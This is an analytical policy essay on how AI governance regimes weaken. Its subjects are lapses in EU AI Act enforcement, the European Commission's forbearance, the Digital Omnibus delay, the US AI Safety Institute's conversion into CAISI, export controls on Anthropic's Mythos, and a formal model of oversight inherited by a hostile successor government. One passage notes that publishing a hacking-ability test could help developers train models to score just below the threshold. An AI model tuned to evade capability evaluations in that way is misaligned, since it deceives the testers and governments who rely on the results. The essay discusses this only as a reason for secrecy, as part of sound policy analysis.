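European privacy law gives regulators in other countries more power. When national data protection authorities disagree about a cross-border case, their joint board can overrule the authority leading it. Ireland's authority had not wanted to fine Meta, Facebook's owner, for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, but in 2023 the board made it do so, and the fine came to €1.2 billion. The AI Board has no such power. Even the privacy board's power would not have helped the marchers, because it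 does not extend to a police force working inside one country.

The Commission can bring an infringement action against a government for failing to name an authority, for having one that is not independent, or for how its police use cameras. There was time for an interim order before the Budapest march, which took place 102 days after parliament passed the amendments. In the Białowieża case, the Court's vice-president had needed only a week to issue one. The Commission would have had to shorten the usual period for Hungary's reply and show a plausible breach, and the uncertainty about "real-time" use made a breach harder to show.

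National judges can set aside a domestic law that conflicts with EU law, or ask the Court of Justice what EU law requires. Hungary's supreme court gave some help at first. In June 2025 the police banned one LGBT event three times, although its organisers had twice won in that court. But the court upheld the ban in Pécs, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee accuses it of blindly following the old parliament's wishes without regard to EU law. The loyalist chosen in 2020 had led the court since January 2021, which made this remedy weakest in Hungary, where it was most needed.

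The EU can also move powers from national authorities to the AI Office, as the Commission proposed for some systems in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. This helps with large technology companies, because one office can supervise their products for the whole union. The proposal covered AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose maker also built the underlying model. It would not have covered a face-matching register that a state institute runs for the police.

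| Remedy | Who has to act | Time limit | Does it reach a government's own use of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union safeguard procedure | A national authority, then the Commission if someone objects | Six months, or 60 days for a banned practice | Rarely, because that government's own authority would usually have to start it |
| Infringement action | The Commission or another member state | None | Yes |
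| National courts | A person whom the measure affects | None in the Act | Yes, if the judges are independent |
| Supervision by the AI Office | The Commission | None | Only indirectly, through the companies that supply the government |

Two other gaps in the Act help a government that wants to use AI against its own citizens. Each state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so it can exempt its own police from fines. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Hungarian police would have struggled to claim this exclusion because they were enforcing an assembly law, but a government that gave similar work to an intelligence service might try to claim it.

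One of these weaknesses would be easy to repair. A country that names no authority, or names one that its government controls, faces less enforcement. The Act could instead let the AI Office or a neighbouring country's regulator do the work until the government appoints an independent body. A government that delayed would then lose control of enforcement, much as Hungary lost money by delaying in meeting the recovery fund's conditions. Governments would strongly resist this arrangement for police use of AI, and a foreign inspector would still need the police to grant access.

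A wider AI agreement would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its members would probably insist on exempting their armed forces and intelligence services, as the EU's members did. These may be among the most important users of the most capable models, and a national regulator would have no power to check them, even in a country that still shared the agreement's goals.

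## When the central enforcer stops enforcing

Giving enforcement to a central body takes it away from governments that no longer share the regime's goals, but the regime then depends on that body's willingness to act. Between 2004 and 2018, the European Commission, the EU's main central enforcer, cut the number of infringement actions it opened each year by two-thirds, although the EU had gained members and citizens' complaints had reached record levels.

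### The missing lawsuits

In *Where Have the Guardians Gone*, a conference draft whose final version appeared in 2023, the political scientists Kelemen and Pavone (2022) counted infringement actions from 1978 to 2019. For the years since 2002, they used the Commission's own database. Letters of formal notice, the first step in a case, rose from 95 in 1978 to 1,952 in 2004, then fell to 643 in 2018. Referrals to the Court of Justice rose from 15 to 259 over the same period, then fell by 87 percent to a low of 34 in 2016. The decline affected most countries and nearly every policy area.

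Kelemen and Pavone call this forbearance, which means deliberately not enforcing a law despite having the means to do so. They interviewed 24 people, 17 of them Commission insiders, and traced the choice to a conflict between the Commission's two main jobs. The Commission needs governments' votes to pass the laws it proposes, but it also sues those governments for breaking existing laws. After José Manuel Barroso became Commission president in 2004, national leaders kept berating him at summits about cases that civil servants had opened without his knowledge. One official remembered him arriving with a pilot's wheeled bag full of briefings on the cases.

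Barroso and Catherine Day, who became the Commission's top civil servant in 2005, took control of the process. They paused decisions on cases in the month before each summit. From 2008 a procedure called EU Pilot required officials to hold confidential talks with a government before opening most cases. Officials now needed a commissioner's approval to take up a suspected breach, and they could drop one without the agreement of the Commission's lawyers, which they had previously needed. Complainants could not follow the talks, which made it harder for them to pressure the government.

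Governments later sent the Commission a joint letter praising the new system. A former official explained why: "of course they are supportive, because they get off the hook!" Barroso's successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, found that EU Pilot also delayed the cases he wanted to bring, and made it optional. Ambassadors lobbied to keep it, including the Dutch ambassador, whose government usually calls for stricter enforcement. The number of cases the Commission opens by choice recovered only partly. Officials had learned not to spend months on a file their superiors would probably shelve.

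### Other explanations for the fall

Complaints to the Commission increased, and so did the number of questions that national judges sent to the Court of Justice, which often concern national laws that conflict with EU law. This is evidence against some scholars' view that governments simply became more law-abiding. Private lawsuits in national courts and the Commission's own cases had grown together for decades before 2004, so one had not been replacing the other. That makes it less likely that the Commission left more of the work to private lawsuits, as other scholars suggest.

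The Commission's explanation was that talks had settled many disputes without a lawsuit, leaving it free to concentrate on serious breaches. Interviewees agreed that EU Pilot cleared up some misunderstandings, as the managerial view of compliance would predict. There is less evidence that the Commission concentrated on serious breaches. If it had kept the important cases and dropped the trivial ones, larger panels of judges should have heard a growing share of its cases, but Kelemen and Pavone found no such change. They also point out that the Commission's success rate stayed at about 90 percent, but that is weaker evidence because a rate that high could hardly have risen much.

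Limited staff is harder to rule out. The EU grew from 15 members to 25 in a single day in 2004, and the evidence against this explanation comes from interviews, not staffing figures. Still, former officials described finished files that their superiors put on hold for political reasons, which a shortage of lawyers would not explain.

The decline in enforcement is well documented, and forbearance seems the most likely main cause. The evidence for the motive is weaker, since some of the harshest accounts come from lawyers who had lost influence. Interviewees agreed that the Commission was lenient with everyone and did not favour particular governments or parties. But this leniency helps a drifting government most, because that government has the most breaches to overlook. In *Treaties Without a Guardian*, Scheppele (2023) calls the Commission's record on the rule of law "spotty at best".

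### A forecast of retreat

*A decade of rule of law toolbox* (2025), by the Dublin law professor Laurent Pech, is gloomier still. Pech forecast that the EU would stop creating tools to protect the rule of law and stop making effective use of the ones it had. Instead, the Commission and the Council would publish reports and non-binding recommendations, and claim progress where there was little. He expected this mainly because parties hostile to this kind of enforcement had gained seats in the European Parliament, and governments in established democracies had themselves begun to defy courts. France, for example, had deported a man despite an order from the European Court of Human Rights.

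The events of 2026 only partly support Pech's forecast. The Commission kept Hungary's funds frozen until voters removed Orbán, kept charging the migration fine under his successor, and won the case about Article 2. But it had started all three before the forecast. It did less about newer breaches. There is no sign of a case over facial recognition at Pride marches, and the Council never voted under Article 7. The change of government in Budapest removed the most obvious test of the forecast. A better test would be a new government that starts dismantling its courts when the Commission needs its vote.

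Pech also accuses the Commission of enforcing the rules selectively. It has used the conditionality regulation against Hungary alone, and both the Parliament and the EU's auditors have criticised its failure to explain why. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 under special monitoring of their courts and anti-corruption efforts. According to Pech, the Commission never brought an infringement action on any of the monitored issues, and it ended the monitoring, citing "remarkable progress" that its own reports contradicted. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release documents about the talks it held with Hungary before unfreezing funds in December 2023.

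Orbán's supporters made the opposite complaint, that Brussels was singling Hungary out. The two complaints are compatible, because an enforcer that rarely acts and seldom explains its choices will look political whenever it does act, even when the breaches are unusually serious, as Hungary's were. It may also be tempted to use its discretion over lawsuits as leverage. A former official told Kelemen and Pavone that Juncker's chief of staff saw the threat of a lawsuit as a "stick behind the door" in negotiations over other matters.

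### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament backed its own version by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

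| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

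The law also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Companies must now support staff in learning about it but need not guarantee a particular level of understanding. In other respects the law made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The law did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

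The official reason for the delay was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the law required, and some countries would have had nobody to check compliance. Governments had also pressed for simpler rules. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, lists the law among ten simplification packages that followed a call from EU leaders. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

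Shortly before the proposal, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider digital package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The AI law's exemption for existing systems supports their concern. A high-risk system that is on sale before the new date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling identical copies. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to sell hiring software that may never have to comply. Systems for public authorities, possibly including the face-matching system available to the Hungarian police, have until August 2030 to comply.

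Postponing the rules was still different from the forbearance that Kelemen and Pavone describe. Elected lawmakers changed the dates in public and by a large majority, and anyone can read their reasons. The standards were in fact late. But designers of other regimes should worry that governments had failed to appoint the regulators that the Act required, and that this failure then helped to justify a delay for everyone.

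There is no sign that the Commission opened an infringement case against any government for missing the deadline to name its AI authorities. It was still acting on other missed deadlines. In September 2026 it opened cases against nearly all member states for failing to put directives on energy, pollution and human trafficking into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The difference may be procedural. The Commission automatically opens a case when a government fails to report that it has put a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so this automatic step does not apply, and the Commission has to decide whether to open a case against a government for not naming an authority.

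### More power for the AI Office

The final law kept the proposed transfer of power to the AI Office. The office alone now supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. It can inspect a company's premises, order changes and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. National regulators still supervise some systems that run on their maker's own model, including those used in critical infrastructure or the courts, and those that police forces provide.

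This protects people in a country whose regulator has drifted from the Act's goals, but it also stops a willing regulator from acting when the AI Office doesn't. Suppose the Dutch authority suspects that a company that trained its own model is using it in a chatbot that manipulates vulnerable users, which the Act forbids. The authority can't open a case itself and has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't.

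The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. It can now test models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before that date, its unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

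On 1 September the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. By mid-October, incidents at AI labs had given the Commission its first real test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But requesting information is an easy first step, and it is little indication of whether the Commission would take a popular American model off the market.

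### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies with the largest general-purpose models are American, and the US government has repeatedly threatened to retaliate against European digital rules:

- On 21 February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations.
- On 25 August 2025, he threatened countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory with new tariffs and limits on chip exports.
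- On 5 September 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day.
- On 24 November 2025, five days after the Omnibus proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.
- On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner responsible for digital policy, and four other Europeans from entering the United States.

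These threats did not stop the Commission from imposing fines. They may have affected the timing, since an objection from the EU's trade commissioner reportedly delayed the Google fine by a few days. They may also have discouraged cases that never became public. The Omnibus is poor evidence of American influence, because European governments and companies wanted a delay for their own reasons. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep enforcing the rules and to seek an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. It also reports criticism within Europe that enforcement of the AI Act was too slow and short of resources.

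The Commission's position with Washington is similar to Barroso's with the national leaders. Enforcing the law makes it harder for the Commission to get what it wants from a government, which in this case is lower tariffs and support for Ukraine. The United States has no vote in the Council, but it can threaten European exports and chip supplies. The central body of a global AI agreement would face the same pressure without the leverage the EU gets from its market of 450 million people.

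### Making a passive enforcer act

One safeguard is to let people harmed by a breach go to court. National courts are little help where the government controls the judges, and the Court has held since 1989 that individuals can't force the Commission to open an infringement action. To challenge an EU decision, they usually have to show that it affects them directly and individually, a test that dates from 1963. In 2022 associations of European judges challenged the Council's approval of recovery money for Poland, but the EU's General Court dismissed their cases in 2024 because the associations did not meet that test. A Romanian prosecutors' association challenged the end of the monitoring there and lost on similar grounds in 2025. Both groups appealed. Pech thinks the test is far too narrow. Relaxing it would bring the Court many more cases, including some from companies that want to block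 enforcement.

The European Parliament has an easier route into court. Its 2021 suit over the Commission's failure to use the conditionality regulation may have helped prompt the Commission to act, though the Commission had also been waiting for the Court to uphold the regulation. But the Parliament needs a majority to sue, and it can't make the Commission start an infringement action. Members may also lack interest. Several told Kelemen and Pavone that most of their colleagues find infringement cases boring.

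Separating the Commission's two jobs would deal with the conflict more directly, because an independent agency that only enforced the law would not need governments' support for new laws. Pech mentions this idea but considers it unrealistic for now. An agency would still need a budget, and governments could limit its reach. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, is independent of the Commission, but countries can choose whether to join, and Hungary under Orbán stayed out.

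Automatic triggers leave the enforcer less to decide. They work for late directives because anyone can see whether a government has met the deadline. They are much less useful for deciding whether a court is independent or a model is safe. Lawmakers can also switch them off. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, until lawmakers replaced that date. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it declared the standards ready, with a final deadline in case it never did. The Parliament and the Council preferred new fixed dates, which gave the Commission less control over the timing, but lawmakers can change those dates too.

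The AI Office's four-month deadline is an example of a duty to decide. It prevents requests from getting stuck in endless talks, as complaints did under EU Pilot. But the AI Office can meet the deadline by refusing the request. The law requires it to publish decisions to fine a company, accept a company's promises or close a formal case, but not a refusal to open one. The Dutch government could probably challenge a refusal in the Court of Justice, though the ruling might well come too late to help.

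A stronger rule would return the case to the national regulator if the AI Office refused or missed the deadline. The regulator could then act within its own country, and the AI Office would have to give public reasons to stop it. Companies would face less consistent enforcement. A regulator that no longer shared the regime's goals might also use the power to harass a firm its government disliked, so the right to appeal to a court would matter. A wider AI agreement could include a similar rule. Its central body would probably also negotiate new commitments and depend on the leading states for access to their models, so it would have even more reason than the Commission has to avoid offending those states.

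## When a leading state gives its AI safety bodies a new purpose

Since American companies build most of the leading AI models, other governments have a stake in how the United States tests them. The country has had an office for this since 2023, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a new list of tasks. A year later the same administration took two of the world's most capable models off the market, which the Biden administration had never done despite its concern about AI safety.

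### From institute to centre

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, so it relied on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, study how to measure and reduce their risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. By the end of 2024, the two institutes had published the results of joint tests of one model from each company.

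President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 but left the institute in place. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff were not invited, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Days later, reports emerged that the administration would fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for".

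The AI Safety Institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complains of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promises that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them. The statement's list of tasks is more informative. The table compares it with NIST's early announcements and with the aims of the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, as reported in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

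| Task | Founding period | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Under voluntary agreements with developers | The same | Kept |
| Work with other agencies | Joint tests of national security risks | The same | Kept |
| Risks to study | A wide range, including safety in general | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Guidelines | For safe, secure and trustworthy AI | For the security of AI systems | Narrowed |
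| Safety advice to developers | Suggest improvements to their models | Not listed | Dropped |
| Labelling AI-generated content | One of Kelly's priorities | Not listed | Dropped |
| Rival countries' AI | Not listed | Assess its abilities, its spread and any hidden backdoors | Added |
| Service to industry | Not listed | Act as companies' main contact in government | Added |
| Work abroad | Develop methods with allies | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards | Replaced |

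The two "dropped" rows are less certain than the others, because a task may continue even if a press release doesn't mention it. The last row matters most for an international regime. An office that had helped allies learn to test models now had instructions to oppose some of the rules those allies might write based on those tests.

### Three more name changes

Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, just after the Paris summit. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. That December, the international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. The United States had hosted the network's first meeting, in San Francisco, and Britain now coordinates it.

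The last change came in May 2026, when NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST had launched it in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. According to The National, NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and would help it carry out Trump's AI action plan. The consortium's six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

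The British case shows the risk of reading too much into names. Britain's institute dropped "safety" from its name, as the American one did, but it went on publishing, kept a budget about eight times the American institute's, and took on more of the network's work.

### Is this drift?

A month after the American change, Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

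For the first year the evidence mostly favoured MacKenzie. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models, raising the number of participating companies from two to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements to fit the centre's new directives. The institute had started a taskforce on national security testing in 2024 with agencies from four other departments, and by May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The centre also kept publishing evaluations, though a prominent one from September 2025 covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek and so fell under its new tasks.

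The centre's budget is weak evidence either way. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts it at $15 million. Both figures are tiny for the work involved, but the centre was also short of money under the previous president, when Congress set aside only about $10 million in 2024.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, has filled in since. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. The order's last deadline was 1 August, but the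 centre was still not publishing in November. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

The centre also moved closer to the president. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that proximity to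 Trump could bring the centre attention and money, and both could happen.

Whether this amounts to drift depends on what the regime is for. If it exists to stop models from helping people build weapons or break into computer networks, the United States still shares that goal and has tested more companies' models for those dangers than before. If it also exists to give governments common knowledge and common rules, the United States has moved away from that goal, openly and in writing. It is too early to call the change lasting, since one administration made it and another could reverse it. The loss of public reports seems better evidence of drift than the new names, because other countries can no longer see what the testers find.

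Drift can happen without bad faith. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump won. An ally that had built its plans around the old institute would have had the same problem even if every step had been perfectly democratic.

### An order that required nothing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. This alarmed an administration that had promised to keep out of the industry's way, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a procedure for "covered frontier models":

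1. Agencies build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as covered.
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
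3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states nothing in this procedure authorises compulsory licensing. The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

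Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went outside the voluntary procedure and applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, and they did not return until 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

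Next, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of to the public as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The progressive think tank argues that the government now effectively licenses models. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendlier to the administration's technology policy, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

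Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system, because the order cites no statute that allows one and Congress has not passed such a law. That is probably right about a formal system, but the administration never announced one. It used an existing export power against one company and then made a request to that company's main competitor, so there was no general rule for a judge to strike down.

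The withdrawal may well have been justified. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same to a model with these abilities. The government also acted against a leading developer within days, whereas the usual complaint about AI governance is that states cannot act fast enough. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, objected to how it made the decision. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, he said the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed, and that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

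The export ban raises a further difficulty for other countries because it was aimed at foreigners, including the citizens of allies. It protected American security as the American government saw it, and no other government had a say in when it began or ended. A state that can stop a dangerous release is a valuable enforcer, but the United States used its power to decide who abroad could have the model, which is different from making the model safe for everyone.

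### Rules that only the participants can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would know the details.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that it wanted the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the arrangement. Later that month the two sides agreed on what the government would look for. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds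 All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the framework is seven pages long. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified material, secrets protected by other laws and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

It makes sense to keep a test of hacking ability secret, because publishing it would tell criminals which models to look for and might help developers train their models to score just below the threshold. The reason for keeping the legal basis secret is less clear. Conner raises a question that matters to allies, which is whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with other governments. Britain's institute has tested American models before release since 2024. If the framework restricts this, Britain may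 first learn of it when a company refuses a request for access.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it withdrew the company's models. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any restrictions. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

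In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's main argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

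The government's argument has some merit, because an army would be foolish to rely on software that its supplier could alter or disable during an operation it disapproved of. But AI safety rules generally depend on developers keeping this control, so that they can correct a misbehaving model or take it offline. The Commerce Department depended on it in June, when Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable. If governments start to treat this control as a defect, developers who want government work will have a reason to give it up.

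The case also affects what companies will tell the testers. Anthropic's testing agreement is voluntary and was still in force in May, three months into the dispute. A company in that position must consider that one part of the government may use what another part learns. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the centre's move towards the White House makes the worry more reasonable.

### A model of inherited oversight

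*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) gives a formal model of how a new government can turn its predecessor's safeguards to other ends. The model concerns governments that use AI for administrative decisions, such as permits or benefit claims, so it applies to safety institutes only by analogy.

It has three stages. Lawmakers first set slow-changing safeguards, such as limits on who can submit decisions for review and how fast courts can reverse them. The government then decides how much of its work to put through AI-assisted review (the scale, x) and how far to standardise that review (the codification, s). Finally, a successor takes over the whole system and, with some probability, wants to escape the checks on its power.

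The review either passes or flags each proposed action. Since the law always leaves some cases unclear, a hostile successor can submit one version after another, see which ones pass, and build up a set of approved actions that together weaken the checks. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that this succeeds is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η × x × s))

Here μ₀ is the weakness that would exist without any standardised system, and η measures how easily insiders can learn from repeated attempts. Better safeguards lower both. The successor might also simply break the rules in the open and get away with it, with probability F₀. The total chance that the checks fail is then

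F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × (1 − p)

Standardisation lowers F₀, because clear rules and records make open abuse easier to catch, but it raises p, because a stable rule is easier to learn. Peterson assumes that the gains against open abuse shrink as standardisation increases, so beyond some point more standardisation can make failure more likely. The illustrative figures below use μ₀ = 0.05, η = 0.5, x = 1 and F₀ = 0.4 × (1 − s)², which falls from 40 percent to zero as s rises from 0 to 1.

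| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Checks fail in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Half (s = 0.5) | 10% | 26% | 33% |
| Full (s = 1) | 0% | 42% | 42% |

In this example, full standardisation is hardly safer than none. Peterson also shows that pressure to save money can push a government past the danger point even if its safeguards don't change, and that later democratic governments may undo only part of the expansion because dismantling it is expensive.

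The results depend on several assumptions. If clearer rules shrink the grey area fast enough, the rise in the last row disappears. The basic model treats each weak point as separate, but agencies that share software probably share its weaknesses, and that would make matters worse. The model also leaves out officials who leak or refuse orders, and it assumes that the people who built the system meant well. The argument is theoretical, and Peterson offers signs to look for in real governments but no data from them.

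The American case fits the part of Peterson's argument about inheritance. The Trump administration took over a testing office, its company agreements and its taskforce, and adapted them to new aims with far less effort than building them would have taken. The case fits Peterson's mechanism less closely. Peterson worries about rules that insiders know too well, but here the danger came from too few fixed rules. Export law already gave the Commerce Department wide discretion, so nobody in Washington had to probe a standardised test for gaps in June 2026.

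One distinction in Peterson's model is still useful: records that let outsiders check a decision always reduce the risk, and only the standardisation that helps insiders increases it. The secret framework helps insiders instead of outsiders, because officials and participating companies can learn where the line is but Congress, the courts and other governments can't. The model also supports keeping evaluators separate from decision-makers, whereas the plan to move the centre's senior officials into the White House would bring them together.

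Congress could restore some of that distance. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Lutnick could rewrite the centre's purpose in a press release partly because no statute defined it. A statute would make another rewrite slower and more public, but other countries could tell whether the testing was continuing only if the statute also required the centre to publish its results.

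## Leaving, expelling and paralysing: what happens when a powerful member turns away

An AI agreement would depend on the United States and China far more than the EU depended on Hungary, so the closer precedents are agreements that lost a major power's support. The United States turned against the World Trade Organization's appeal court but stayed in the organisation, and in 2018 it left the Iran nuclear deal. Both arrangements partly survived, but only for some members.

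### The trade court that ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets the rules for most of the world's trade and hears governments' complaints about each other. A panel of experts decides each case first. Until 2019 the loser could then appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven judges served four-year terms and sat three to a case. To stop any single government from obstructing a case, the WTO's founders made a panel's report take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But they required consensus to appoint appeal judges, so one member could block an appointment.

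The Obama administration opposed the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. In December 2019 two of the last three judges finished their terms, and the one who remained could not hear an appeal alone. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. The policy has now lasted through two changes of president, which makes it a clearer case of drift than the renaming of the American AI Safety Institute.

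The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations to which members had never agreed. In the autumn of 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some other governments shared part of this concern. In 2019 David Walker, a New Zealand diplomat, drafted a decision that restated the limits on the judges' powers, but the United States rejected it, arguing that the judges had already ignored those limits. Consultation and clarification, the managerial remedies of Chayes and Chayes, were sensible to try in a dispute about what the rules meant, but they did not bring the judges back.

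A government that loses a case can now appeal to a court with no judges, and the panel's report cannot take effect until the appeal is over. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. The United States did it in January 2023 after losing several cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs. The same may happen to Brazil, which asked on 24 November 2026 for a panel on American duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on its goods. The United States objected, but an objection normally delays a panel only until the complaining government asks again. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal and keep the ruling from taking effect.

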